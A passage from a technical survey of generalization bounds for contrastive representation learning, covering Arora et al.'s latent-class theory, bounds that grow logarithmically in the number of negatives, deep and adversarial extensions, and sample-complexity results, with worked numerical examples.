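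In a collision, the positive and the negative are independent draws from one class, so the margin averages zero. For a fixed anchor, the margin's standard deviation is at most √2 times the class's largest standard deviation times the anchor's length. The hinge loss exceeds 1 by at most the margin's absolute value, so C_same(f) − 1 ≤ √2 · s(f), which is why s(f) controls the bracket. For the base-2 logistic loss, the constant is √2/log 2 ≈ 2.04.

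Write c′ for this constant and Gen for the sampling term of Lemma A.2. Theorem 4.5 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder f in the class satisfies

D_μ(f̂) ≤ C_diff(f) + c′ (τ/(1 − τ)) s(f) + Gen/(1 − τ)

The left side is for the trained encoder f̂, and the f on the right can be any encoder in the encoder class. So, given enough tuples, training succeeds if some encoder in that class separates the data classes and keeps each one compact. With 100 equal data classes, the factor τ/(1 − τ) is only 1/99, so a fair amount of spread within each is acceptable.

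### More than one negative

With k negatives, a tuple can contain several collisions. Let τ_k be the probability of at least one collision. The proof bounds the loss on all k margins by the loss on the colliding ones plus the loss on the others. The coefficient of s(f) becomes c′kτ/(1 − τ_k), and the sampling term is divided by 1 − τ_k. The table shows both factors for 100 equally likely classes.

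| k | Collision probability τ_k | Factor on the sampling term | Factor on c′s(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 1.04 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 1.11 | 0.111 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 1.65 | 0.826 |
| 256 | 0.924 | 13.1 | 33.5 |

For k ≥ 4, C_diff(f) has nearly the same factor as the sampling term. Part of the growth in the last column comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the largest of several colliding scores by the sum of their absolute values. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, the largest grows far more slowly than the sum.

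The downstream tasks also change. The theorem covers tasks made from the classes in a tuple, given that the anchor's class does not recur among the negatives. Some negatives can share a class, so a task may have fewer than k + 1 classes. To get a bound for exactly (k + 1)-way tasks, Arora and colleagues divide by the probability that all k + 1 sampled classes are distinct. With 100 equally likely classes, this probability is 0.90 for k = 4 and 0.57 for k = 10, but less than one in a million for k = 50. If the classes are not equally likely, the theorem also weights the tasks unevenly. *About contrastive unsupervised representation learning for classification and its convergence* (2020) gives further results for many negatives in the same model, and later papers dispute how the link to classification depends on k.

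### Why training can miss the best encoder

Theorem 4.5 compares the trained encoder's classification performance with the contrastive behaviour of other encoders. A more natural guarantee would be that f̂ performs nearly as well downstream as the best encoder in the class. In the lecture slides *Theory for representation learning*, Arora (2019) calls this the "dream result" and notes that it is impossible for arbitrary encoders and tasks, as small counterexamples show.

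Suppose there are two equally likely classes with one input each. The encoder f₁ maps the inputs to (1, r) and (−1, 2r), and the only other encoder, f₀, maps both to the origin. The first coordinate separates the classes under f₁, so a linear probe with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has margins of 2 and a hinge loss of zero. Let r = 3. The representations are then a = (1, 3) and b = (−1, 6), with inner products a·a = 10, b·b = 37 and a·b = 17.

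| Anchor and positive | Negative | Probability | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | ¼ | 0 | 1 |
| b | b | ¼ | 0 | 1 |
| a | b | ¼ | 10 − 17 = −7 | 8 |
| b | a | ¼ | 37 − 17 = 20 | 0 |

The contrastive risk of f₁ is the average of the last column, 2.5. The risk of f₀ is 1, so training selects f₀, whose downstream loss is 1 for every linear classifier. More tuples make this choice more certain. A guarantee of the form D(f̂) ≤ α·D(f) fails for every constant α, because D(f₁) is zero.

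The second coordinate causes the problem. It is irrelevant to the task, and a linear probe can give it zero weight, but it still contributes to the inner product. Within-class spread is not a factor, since each class has a single input and s(f₁) = 0. The mean classifier also fails. It assigns both inputs to the second class, and its average loss of 4 equals the Jensen bound, (2.5 − 0.5)/0.5. *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), which uses the same latent-class model, warns that the analysis may be loose when the mean classifier performs poorly. Here the best probe has zero loss, so the bound is loose by 4.

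A richer class of encoders would avoid the problem if it also contained the encoder that keeps only the first coordinate, with representations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). That encoder would have a contrastive risk of 0.5, the lowest possible, so training would select it.

Within-class spread also rules out a weaker guarantee, that f̂ performs comparably to every encoder whose mean classifier works well. In a construction by Arora and colleagues, each class has two equally likely inputs and its own direction, perpendicular to those of the other classes. An encoder g maps one input to a vector of length 1.5r in that direction and the other to a vector of length 0.5r. For r = 3, the lengths are 4.5 and 1.5, the class average has length 3, and the mean classifier's margins are at least 4.5, so its downstream hinge loss is zero.

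With one negative, g has no loss unless a collision occurs. In half of collisions, the positive and the negative are the same input, and the loss is 1. In a quarter, the negative is the long vector and the positive is the short one, and the loss is 14.5 or 5.5 depending on the anchor, with an average of 10. In the remaining quarter, the loss is zero. So C_same(g) = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. With two equal classes, g's contrastive risk is 1.5, so training again selects f₀, which has risk 1.

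With 100 classes and one negative, collisions are rare and the contrastive risk of g is 0.03. That risk rises to 0.29 with 10 negatives and 1.31 with 50, while the hinge risk of f₀ stays at 1 for any number of negatives. With 37 or more negatives, training therefore selects f₀, the useless encoder.

*Theoretical Insights into Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Khandeparkar, 2019), a student report by one of Arora's co-authors, works through this construction and a variant that needs far fewer true collisions, in which the encoder cannot tell apart the classes within a cluster. Suppose there are 10,000 classes in 100 clusters, and g assigns one direction to each cluster. Only about 1% of two-way tasks pair two classes from the same cluster, so the average downstream loss is about 0.01. But the contrastive risk is the same as with 100 classes, so training still moves away from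 g at 37 negatives, even though the chance of a true class collision is below 0.4%. Khandeparkar considers the variant more realistic because an encoder of limited capacity may well group related classes together.

### A guarantee for concentrated classes

Both failures disappear under a stronger assumption. Suppose that, within every class, f(x) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that in every direction its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let D_{μ,γ}(f) be the mean classifier's average risk under a hinge loss that reaches zero only at a margin of γ, max{0, 1 − v/γ}. Arora and colleagues show that, for any ε > 0 and R ≥ 1,

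C_diff(f) ≤ γ D_{μ,γ}(f) + ε, where γ = 1 + 2Rσ√(2 log R + log(3/ε))

The proof splits each contrastive margin into the mean classifier's margin and a noise term, which comes from using single examples in place of class averages. The noise lowers the margin by γ − 1 or more with probability at most ε/(3R²). If the drop is smaller, the contrastive loss is at most γ times the mean classifier's loss with margin γ. Otherwise the loss is at most 1 + 2R², and these rare cases add at most ε to the expected loss.

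Inserting this into Theorem 4.5 gives Corollary 5.1.1:

D_μ(f̂) ≤ γ D_{μ,γ}(f) + c′ (τ/(1 − τ)) s(f) + Gen/(1 − τ) + ε

The paper prints the factor on Gen in this corollary as τ/(1 − τ), which must be a misprint for 1/(1 − τ). Theorem 4.5 implies the corrected factor, and the conference poster by Arora and colleagues also has it. With 100 equally likely classes, the misprint would make the sampling term a hundred times too small.

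The bound now compares the trained encoder with any encoder in the function class that has compact classes and a mean classifier with wide margins. How compact the classes must be depends on R. For R = 3, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the required margin γ is 2.7. Perpendicular class averages of length close to 3 give margins near 9, so the first term can be zero. With 100 equal classes, s(f) is at most 0.3 and its term adds less than 0.005, so the total is about 0.015 before the sampling term. With σ = 1, γ would be 17.9, close to the maximum possible margin of 18 at this radius.

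Widening the margins increases the complexity term in the other half of the bound. Scaling the previous section's linear encoders up to R = 3 multiplies this term by 9, from 0.14 to 1.2 for a million tuples with one negative each. Bringing it back to 0.14 would take 81 million tuples.

### Blocks of similar examples

The Jensen step loses accuracy because a single positive and a single negative are noisy stand-ins for their class averages. Data often come in larger groups, such as the sentences of a paragraph. Arora and colleagues therefore propose a loss that compares the anchor with the average of b positives from its own class and the average of b negatives from another random draw of a class:

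C_block(f) = E ℓ( f(x)·( (1/b) Σᵢ f(xᵢ⁺) − (1/b) Σᵢ f(xᵢ⁻) ) )

Applying Jensen's inequality twice gives

D_μ(f) ≤ (C_block(f) − τ)/(1 − τ) ≤ (C(f) − τ)/(1 − τ)

The block loss is thus at least as good a surrogate as the ordinary loss with one negative. As b grows, the block averages approach the class averages and the first inequality approaches equality. In the two-class example with lengths 4.5 and 1.5, the contrastive risk of g falls from 1.5 with single examples to 1.19 with b = 2 and 0.87 with b = 5. At b = 5 it is below the risk of f₀, so training selects the useful encoder. Blocks would not help with the vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 6), because each class has only one input and averaging changes nothing. Arora and colleagues did not compare the sampling gaps of the two losses.

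### The 2019 experiments

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100 and on Wiki-3029, a dataset they built from 3,029 Wikipedia articles. Each article is a class, with 200 of its sentences as examples. They trained a standard convolutional network with 4 negatives per anchor on CIFAR-100, and a recurrent network with 8 on Wiki-3029. They drew each positive from the anchor's labelled class. For CIFAR-100, Khandeparkar describes picking one of the 100 classes at random and then sampling images from it. The experiments therefore satisfy the model's main assumption by design, so they cannot test whether it holds for pairs collected without labels.

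The table compares these encoders with encoders of the same architecture that Arora and colleagues trained with standard supervised learning. It gives accuracy in per cent, with either a trained linear classifier or the mean classifier on top.

| Task | Supervised encoder, trained classifier | Supervised encoder, mean classifier | Contrastive encoder, trained classifier | Contrastive encoder, mean classifier |
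|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-3029, two-way | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Wiki-3029, ten-way | 89.1 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| Wiki-3029, all 3,029 classes | 43.2 | 33.2 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, two-way | 97.2 | 95.9 | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100, five-way | 92.7 | 89.8 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 72.1 | 69.9 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The contrastive encoders do well on small tasks, and on Wiki-3029 they nearly match the supervised ones. On the 100-way CIFAR-100 task, the contrastive encoder reaches only 36.9% accuracy, against 72.1% for the supervised one, even though class labels determined the training pairs. Arora and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover tasks with all the classes. Two-way accuracy can be good while 100-way accuracy is poor, because in the 100-way task the right class must outscore all 99 others. The mean classifier's two-way error of 8% means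 that, on average, about eight of the 99 wrong classes outscore the right one.

The mean classifier is nearly as accurate as the trained one on small tasks, which suggests that bounds proved for it are not badly loose there. It also works well on the supervised encoders, although it was not designed for them. Those encoders also had contrastive losses as low as 0.4, even though they were trained to minimise a different loss. Both findings support the premise of Corollary 5.1.1 that realistic families of encoders include some that make data classes compact and well separated. They do not establish the sub-Gaussian condition itself, which is stricter.

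To test label efficiency, Arora and colleagues trained a supervised encoder on a tenth of CIFAR-100, 50 images per class. A contrastive encoder whose mean classifier used the same number of labels beat it by almost 4 points on the 100-way task and by 5 points on two-way tasks. But that label count excludes the labels used to build the contrastive pairs, so the comparison probably overstates what unlabelled data would achieve.

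The closest check on the transfer theorem is a plot of losses on Wiki-3029 during training. The supervised loss roughly follows the contrastive loss on held-out data as both fall. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since an upper bound would allow the supervised loss to drop much further than the contrastive loss. The plot follows only one network as it improves, so it is weak evidence that contrastive loss would rank different networks correctly.

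The experiments on the number of negatives are harder to interpret. Khandeparkar reports two-way accuracy on CIFAR-100 for different values of k and numbers of samples per class.

| Negatives | 50 samples | 250 samples | 500 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 72.8 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| k = 2 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 91.5 |
| k = 4 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| k = 10 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

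With 1,000 samples per class, accuracy falls by four points between k = 4 and k = 10, which Khandeparkar attributes to collisions. The rest of the table gives little support for this explanation. With 50 samples, k = 10 gave the highest accuracy, and with k = 1, accuracy fell by two points when the number of samples doubled from 250 to 500, so differences of a few points may be noise. Arora and colleagues also found that very large k hurt performance on Wiki-3029, where they tried up to 50 negatives. With 3,029 classes and 50 negatives, under 2% of tuples contain a collision, so if the effect is real, clusters of similar articles are a more likely cause than true collisions.

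Increasing the block size from b = 2 to b = 10 raised two-way accuracy modestly, from 88.1% to 89.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.6% to 97.7% on Wiki-3029. Khandeparkar kept the total amount of data constant for CIFAR-100, so the gain there did not come from extra images.

Arora and colleagues also tried blocks on IMDb film reviews, treating the sentences of one review as a block and then classifying reviews as positive or negative. Their method reached 89.7% with blocks of 10, while Quick Thoughts, an earlier contrastive method for sentences, reached at most 87.7% with the same architecture. This is the most realistic of the 2019 tests because the training pairs were built without sentiment labels. However, the theorem does not cover it, because the latent classes are individual reviews and the downstream classes are sentiments.

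## Bounds that barely grow with the number of negatives

The 2019 bound on the sampling gap grows linearly with the number of negatives k, but practitioners train with as many as 65,536 negatives because a large k tends to improve accuracy. In February 2023, Lei and colleagues proved a bound in which k appears only inside a logarithm, which showed that the linear growth came from the 2019 proof rather than from using many negatives.

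### Measuring change by the largest margin

The 2019 proof measures a change in the k margins by its Euclidean length, which overstates how far the loss can move. If 256 margins all move by 0.1, that length is 1.6, but the loss changes by at most 0.1. For any two sets of margins v and v′, the hinge and logistic losses both satisfy

|ℓ(v) − ℓ(v′)| ≤ maxᵢ |vᵢ − vᵢ′|

If no margin changes by more than t, the hinge loss changes by at most t, because two maxima can differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries. For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to vᵢ has absolute value exp(−vᵢ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−vⱼ)). These k absolute values add up to less than 1, so the logistic loss changes by less than t under the same condition.

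This property is 1-Lipschitz continuity in the ℓ∞ norm. It is stronger than the Euclidean version, since the largest absolute entry of a vector never exceeds the vector's length. Some losses have only the Euclidean version. For example, the sum of the k margins divided by √k has Euclidean constant 1 but ℓ∞ constant √k. With a temperature T, the ℓ∞ constant of the logistic loss becomes 1/T.

### A separate contraction for each triplet

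Part of the improvement doesn't need the ℓ∞ property. A tuple with k negatives contains k triplets, each made of the anchor, the positive and one negative. Each triplet has a margin f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(xᵢ⁻)). The 2019 proof removes the loss and all k margins in one contraction step, which introduces a factor of √(6k)·R. Lei and colleagues instead apply Maurer's inequality twice. The first application removes the loss and gives each margin its own random sign, which introduces a factor of √2. The second treats each triplet as a data point and removes the inner products. A single margin depends on only three representations and has Lipschitz constant √6·R for any k, so this step introduces a factor of √12·R.

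What remains is the quantity

M = E_σ sup_f Σ [ σ·f(x) + σ′·f(x⁺) + σ″·f(xᵢ⁻) ]

where the sum runs over all nk triplets and every triplet has its own three vectors of random signs. Theorem 4.6 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder in the class satisfies

C(f) ≤ Ĉ(f) + 4√6·R·M/n + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

For the linear encoders f(x) = Ax of the earlier example, M is at most √(3nkd). The complexity term is then 12√2·√(kd/n), which grows like √k, while the 2019 term grows like k. The two terms are equal at k = 4. For smaller k, the 2019 bound is slightly better because using Maurer's inequality twice introduces an extra factor of √2.

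### Covering all the triplets at once

Lei and colleagues use covers to remove the remaining √k. The scores that an encoder gives to the nk training triplets form a list of nk numbers. A cover at scale ε is a finite set of such lists such that every encoder's list is within ε of at least one of them in every entry. If encoders could produce any scores between −2 and 2, a cover at scale 0.5 would need 4 values per triplet and so 4^(nk) lists, but a restricted class of encoders needs far fewer.

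By the ℓ∞ property, if two lists differ by at most ε in every entry, their losses differ by at most ε on every tuple, however many negatives the tuple has. A cover of the triplet scores is therefore also a cover of the tuple losses, with the same size and scale. With only the Euclidean property, the error on a tuple could be √k·ε.

The proof then bounds the size of the cover using the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of triplets whose scores the class can place at least ε/2 above or below chosen thresholds in every combination. The logarithm of the cover's size is at most about this dimension times a squared logarithm. The dimension is at most 4nk·Rad(H)²/ε², where Rad(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the scores over the worst choice of nk training triplets, with repeats allowed.

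A technique called chaining converts covers back into a Rademacher complexity for the losses. It approximates each encoder's losses coarsely, then halves ε repeatedly, and each scale adds about ε√(log(cover size)/n). Since √(log(cover size)) is proportional to √(nk)·Rad(H)/ε, up to logarithms, ε cancels and every scale contributes √k·Rad(H) times a logarithm. Rad(H) is an average over nk triplets and typically falls like √(d/(nk)), so √k also cancels, leaving √(d/n) up to logarithms.

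Let M_max be the largest value of M over all choices of nk training triplets, again with repeats allowed. For a loss with ℓ∞ constant 1, Theorem 4.9 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder satisfies

C(f) ≤ Ĉ(f) + (96√12·R/(n√k))·Q·M_max + 48(R² + 1)/√n + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where Q = 1 + log(4R²n^{3/2}k) · ⌈log₂(R²√n/12)⌉

and the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

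Splitting tuples into triplets does not create new data. The k triplets from each tuple share an anchor and a positive, and the proof uses only the independence between the n tuples. Extra negatives therefore do not tighten the bound, which falls like 1/√n rather than 1/√(nk). Lei and colleagues leave open whether the logarithm of k can be removed. Li and colleagues later used a different method to derive a bound with a term that shrinks as k grows.

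### The rate and the value

A bound with a better rate can still be larger. For the same linear encoder, with d = 128, n = 1,000,000, k = 256 and R = 1, M_max is at most √(3nkd), so the complexity term in Theorem 4.9 is 576·√(d/n)·Q. Here 576·√(d/n) is about 6.5 and Q is 1 + 27.7 × 7 ≈ 195, so the complexity term is about 1,270. The two remaining terms add only 0.1. The 2019 bound gives 20, so the newer bound is about 60 times larger. Both are vacuous, because in this example the hinge loss cannot exceed 3 and the logistic loss cannot exceed 7.55.

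| Complexity term | k = 1 | k = 256 | k = 65,536 | Tuples for a term of 1 at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 bound | 0.14 | 20.1 | 5,137 | 406 million |
| Theorem 4.6 | 0.19 | 3.1 | 49 | 9.4 million |
| Theorem 4.9 | 1,015 | 1,268 | 1,521 | 50 trillion |
| Direct calculation for linear encoders | 0.006 | 0.09 | 1.4 | 8,200 |

The bound in Theorem 4.9 grows by only a fifth between 256 and 65,536 negatives, while the 2019 bound grows 255-fold. But with a million tuples, Theorem 4.9 gives a smaller bound than the 2019 result only above about 19,000 negatives, and a smaller bound than Theorem 4.6 only above 90 million. A different class of encoders would not make Theorem 4.9 useful at this sample size. Lei and colleagues also prove a lower bound on M_max for any class that contains −f whenever it contains f. With n = 1,000,000, k = 256 and R = 1, it implies a complexity term of at least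 45 if any encoder in the class maps a training input to a vector of length 1.

The last row of the table shows that the true sampling gap is small for these encoders. The score of a triplet is xᵀAᵀA(x⁺ − xᵢ⁻), so A matters only through AᵀA, whose Frobenius norm is also at most 1. After the first use of Maurer's inequality, the best achievable agreement with the random signs is at most the Frobenius norm of Σ σ·x(x⁺ − xᵢ⁻)ᵀ. That norm averages at most 2√(nk), because each term in the sum has norm at most 2. The complexity term becomes 4√2·√(k/n), which does not depend on d. With 256 negatives and a million tuples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most about 0.1, including the confidence term for the hinge loss. The other rows come from proofs that handle each representation separately and so lose this structure. This argument works only for linear encoders, and its bound still grows like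 √k.

### A faster rate when the training loss is near zero

The logistic loss flattens as it approaches zero. Its total slope, the sum of the k absolute derivatives above, never exceeds the loss, so when the loss on a tuple is 0.01, the slope is at most 0.01. Lei and colleagues use a version of this property called self-bounding Lipschitz continuity, in which the Lipschitz constant shrinks with the square root of the loss. The hinge loss lacks this property because its slope stays at 1 until the loss reaches zero.

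For fixed R and a class of typical complexity, Theorem 4.12 then gives, up to logarithms,

C(f) ≤ Ĉ(f) + O( √(d/n)·√Ĉ(f) + d/n )

If the training loss is zero, only the d/n term remains. Using ten times as many tuples then reduces the bound by a factor of about 10, compared with about 3.2 at the usual 1/√n rate.

Contrastive training rarely meets this condition. With R = 1 and 256 negatives, the logistic loss cannot fall below 3.57, and a loss of 0.01 requires R to be at least 2.25. Class collisions also limit how low the risk can go. In the latent-class model with 100 equally likely classes, 92% of tuples with 256 negatives contain a collision, and each such tuple has an average loss of at least log 2, so no encoder can have a contrastive risk below 0.64. A training loss near zero would therefore indicate memorisation, and a class of fixed complexity cannot keep memorising as n grows.

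The constants are also much worse. The d/n term comes from squaring a complexity bound, which makes it smaller only if the bound is below 1. With the constants in Lei and colleagues' proof, the linear example with R = 1 gives nearly 300 million.

### Linear and deep encoders

The √d in the linear rate comes from limiting the Frobenius norm of A. Lei and colleagues also analyze a class that limits the sum of the lengths of A's rows, so that only a few coordinates of the representation can have large weights. This replaces √d with √(log d), up to a constant. For d = 128, the factor falls from 11.3 to about 5, a modest gain compared with the constants in Theorem 4.9.

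For a deep network with L layers and d outputs, their bound is proportional to √(dL/n) times the product of the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices. Directly applying earlier work on single-output networks would have given a factor of d instead of √d. They avoid this by handling all the outputs together.

*Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* criticizes the use of the product of Frobenius norms, which can be huge even for a network that does not stretch its inputs. The 64 × 64 identity matrix, for example, has a spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector) of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 8, so the product for ten such layers is 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

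The 2024 proof pools every input from every tuple into one auxiliary dataset of n(k + 2) inputs and covers the network's representations of them. By the ℓ∞ property, small errors in the representations cause only small errors in the losses, and the number of inputs enters only through a logarithm. This needs neither fat-shattering dimension nor the layer-by-layer argument behind the Frobenius norms. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz apart from its weights, the main factor in the resulting bound is

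(1/√n) · Πₗ sₗ² · [ Σₗ (aₗ/sₗ)^{2/3} ]^{3/2}

Here sₗ is an upper bound on the spectral norm of layer l, and aₗ is an upper bound on the distance between the layer's weights and a reference matrix fixed before training. This distance is the sum of the lengths of the rows of the difference between the two matrices. For ten identity layers and a reference of zero, the factor is about 2,000/√n, while the corresponding factor in Lei and colleagues' bound is more than 25 billion/√n.

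The spectral norms appear squared because each score multiplies two representations, so an error passes through the network twice. If each of ten layers can double a vector's length, the product of the norms is 1,024 and its square is about a million. A second theorem replaces one of the two products with the largest representation length observed on the training data. Its proof uses a modified loss that rises to its maximum when a representation exceeds a chosen length. If some tuples contain longer representations, the bound adds their share of the sample. A third theorem uses the observed lengths at every layer.

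The same paper proves a parameter-counting bound that scales like √(W/n), contains the spectral norms only inside a logarithm, and does not depend on the number of negatives. The theorem defines W as the sum of the layer widths, which is the number of neurons, but the discussion after it describes W as the number of parameters. A network with 784 inputs and three layers of width 64 has 192 neurons but about 58,000 weights. With a million tuples, a hinge loss of at most 3 and spectral norms of 1, the bound is roughly 0.75 if W counts neurons and 13 if it counts weights, before a further unstated constant. Counting arguments normally have to cover every weight, so it is safer to read W as the number of weights.

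The paper compares the new bounds with those from 2019 and 2023 on networks trained on MNIST with 10 negatives per anchor. One test varied the depth from 2 to 10 layers, and another varied the width. The new bounds were lower, especially for deep and wide networks. However, the plots omit all constants and logarithms, and in the linear example above, those in Theorem 4.9 multiply √(d/n) by 112,000. The experiment therefore supports the claim about how the bounds scale with depth and width, but it cannot show that any of them is below the largest possible loss.

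### Adversarial training

*Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Zou and Liu, 2023) extends the 2019 framework to adversarial attacks. An attacker may replace the anchor with any input in a small neighbourhood around it, and the loss on a tuple becomes the largest loss the attacker can cause. This loss is still convex in the averages over positives and negatives, so the Jensen bound also holds for the mean classifier's risk under attack, with the adversarial contrastive risk in place of C(f).

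They work out the sampling term for linear and deep encoders with only one negative, so these results do not show how the term grows with k. For deep encoders, the term contains the square root of depth times the number of weights, as well as a squared product of layer norms. *Generalization bounds with logarithmic negative-sample dependence for adversarial contrastive learning* (2024), which Whiteley cites, extends the logarithmic dependence on k to this setting.

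Because the bound contains layer norms, Zou and Liu tested a penalty on Frobenius norms while training a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. In three of four combinations of attack type and strength, the best penalty raised accuracy under attack by about 1.5 points. In the fourth, two smaller penalties had no effect and the largest raised accuracy from 45.9% to 55.6%. Penalising large weights often helps for other reasons, so these results only weakly support the bound.

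### How many tuples are necessary

All these results are upper bounds, so they cannot show that a large sample is necessary. Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, prove matching upper and lower bounds, but for a different learning problem. The dataset is a fixed set of N points, and each training example consists of an anchor and two other points, with a label for which of the two is closer to the anchor. The learner has to predict these labels for new triplets of the same N points. An encoder can assign any d-dimensional vectors to the points, with no network and no limit on the vectors' norms.

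For a fixed error rate, the number of labelled triplets needed is of order min(Nd, N²). With N = 50,000 images and d = 128, Nd is 6.4 million, compared with 125 trillion possible ordered triplets. As the target error rate ε shrinks, the number needed grows like 1/ε if some encoder fits all the comparisons and like 1/ε² otherwise. With k negatives, the upper bound gains a factor of log(k + 1) and the lower bound stays the same, so here too the number of samples needed grows at most logarithmically with k.

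The upper bound comes from counting sign patterns. Whether one point is closer than another to a third depends on the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of their three vectors. The whole assignment has Nd coordinates, and m such polynomials in Nd variables produce far fewer than 2^m sign patterns once m is much larger than Nd. The class therefore cannot fit every labelling of that many triplets.

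The factor N is consistent with the rate √(d/n), under which about d/ε² tuples suffice for any number of data points, because that rate assumes a fixed bound on the encoder's norm. If the N inputs are perpendicular unit vectors and the encoder is linear, a Frobenius norm of 1 means that the squared lengths of all N representations add up to at most 1, so most margins are tiny. Giving every point a representation of length 1 requires a Frobenius norm of √N. The complexity term then becomes proportional to √(Nd/n), and the required number of tuples is again of order Nd.

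Assuming a margin can also remove the dimension from the bound. In *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) study triplets in which the farther point is more than 1 + α times as far from the anchor as the nearer one. They bound the VC dimension, which is the largest number of triplets that the class can label in every possible way. For α below 1, they prove an upper bound of order N/α² for any d, and a matching lower bound when α is at least 1/√N and 1/√d. Earlier bounds by Alon and colleagues had left a gap between N/α and N·log(N)/α². For 50,000 images and α = 0.5, N/α² is 200,000, about a thirtieth of Nd.

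The proof projects the representations onto a random line. Because of the margin, some projection keeps the correct order for a fraction of triplets that exceeds one half by an amount proportional to α. But when the number of triplets is a large enough multiple of N/α², there is a labelling that no arrangement of the N points on a line can match that well. The class therefore cannot produce every labelling of that many triplets.

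Alon and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR and MNIST images and found that their theory predicted its error rate well for a given number of triplets. That error rate concerns comparisons within a fixed dataset, so a low value does not guarantee useful representations of new images. Neither the upper nor the lower bounds involve downstream classes.

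## Separate error terms for positives and negatives, and a guarantee for retrieval

None of the bounds so far improves as the number of negatives k grows. Li and colleagues prove bounds that do, mainly by changing what the training loss is supposed to estimate.

### A target that does not change with k

In the earlier papers, the contrastive risk is the expected loss on a tuple with k negatives, so each k has its own risk. Li and colleagues instead put the average over all possible negatives inside the logarithm:

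C_∞(f) = E [ T·log E_{x⁻} exp(−v/T) ]

Here v is the margin against one negative. The inner average runs over negatives, and the outer one over anchors and positives. The training loss uses the k negatives at hand in place of the inner average:

Ĉ(f) = (1/n) Σⱼ T·log( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−vⱼᵢ/T) )

This loss rescales the logistic loss by T, subtracts a constant through the factor 1/k, and omits the "1 +" inside the logarithm. Li and colleagues expect the omission to have a negligible effect when k is large. Whiteley shows that, for representations of length 1, the effect is at most log(1 + e^{2/T}/k) before multiplying by T. With the 32,768 negatives used for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, this bound is 0.002 at T = 0.5 but 9.6 at T = 0.1. The two losses differ most on tuples that the encoder already separates well, because the logistic loss levels off at zero while this one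 keeps falling.

C_k(f) denotes the expected value of Ĉ(f). Suppose T = 1, the positive has score 1, and a random negative has score 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the margin is 0 or 2. Then C_∞ = log((1 + e^−2)/2) ≈ −0.57, C₁ = −1, C₂ ≈ −0.78 and C₄ ≈ −0.66. The distance to C_∞ shrinks from 0.43 to 0.22 to 0.09, roughly halving each time k doubles.

This changes the meaning of "more negatives" in a bound. When the target is C_k, the number k is part of the definition of the task, and a larger k gives a different task rather than more evidence about the same one. When the target is C_∞, k is a sample size, and extra negatives improve the estimate of a fixed average. The new bounds therefore do not contradict the old ones, since they concern a different gap. Li and colleagues split it in two:

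|C_∞(f) − Ĉ(f)| ≤ |C_∞(f) − C_k(f)| + |C_k(f) − Ĉ(f)|

The first term on the right is the inner error, and the second is the outer error. The outer error is the sampling gap from the earlier papers, for a slightly different loss. The inner error is a bias, the difference between two exact expectations, so more anchors cannot reduce it. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives C_k ≤ C_∞ for every encoder. Too few negatives therefore bias the loss downward, even for an encoder chosen before anyone sees the data.

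### The outer error

When every anchor has its own negatives, the n tuples are independent and the standard Rademacher theorem applies. Li and colleagues consider a network with L layers, W weights and inputs of length at most 1, in which the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the outer error is at most of order

R²·( √(W·log(1 + 8nLR²)) + √log(1/δ) ) / √n

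for all encoders in the class. The number of negatives does not appear, not even inside a logarithm. Lei and colleagues covered the scores on the training triplets, so their cover grew with k. Li and colleagues cover the weights instead. Two networks with nearly equal weights give nearly equal representations of every possible input, however many inputs the sample contains. By the ℓ∞ property from the previous section, their losses are then nearly equal too.

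The disadvantage is the factor W. For the small network of the previous section, with about 58,000 weights and spectral norms of 1, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 48 on the gap with a million anchors. The loss lies between −2 and 2, so the gap cannot exceed 4, and the bound falls to that level only at about 190 million anchors.

### The inner error when each anchor has its own negatives

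The proof begins by rewriting the loss on one tuple as a minimisation over a single number μ:

T·log( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−vᵢ/T) ) = min_μ [ μ − T + (T/k) Σᵢ exp((−vᵢ − μ)/T) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero shows that the best μ is the left-hand side. The last term then equals T and cancels the −T. The same identity holds with all possible negatives in place of the k sampled ones.

Calculating the loss on a tuple is thus a small learning problem that fits one number, μ, to k negatives. C_k is the average training loss of the fitted number, and C_∞ is the lowest true loss that any number can achieve. As with encoders, the training loss is too low on average because μ is fitted to the same negatives used to compute that loss. The inner error is at most the difference between the fitted number's true loss and its training loss.

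Li and colleagues bound this difference through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of a fit changes when someone replaces one data point. A new negative changes only one of the k terms. The expression in brackets has a slope of at most exp(4R²/T) and a curvature of at least exp(−4R²/T)/T, so its minimum moves by an amount proportional to 1/k. They conclude that, for every encoder in the class,

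C_∞(f) − C_k(f) ≤ 2T·exp(8R²/T)/k

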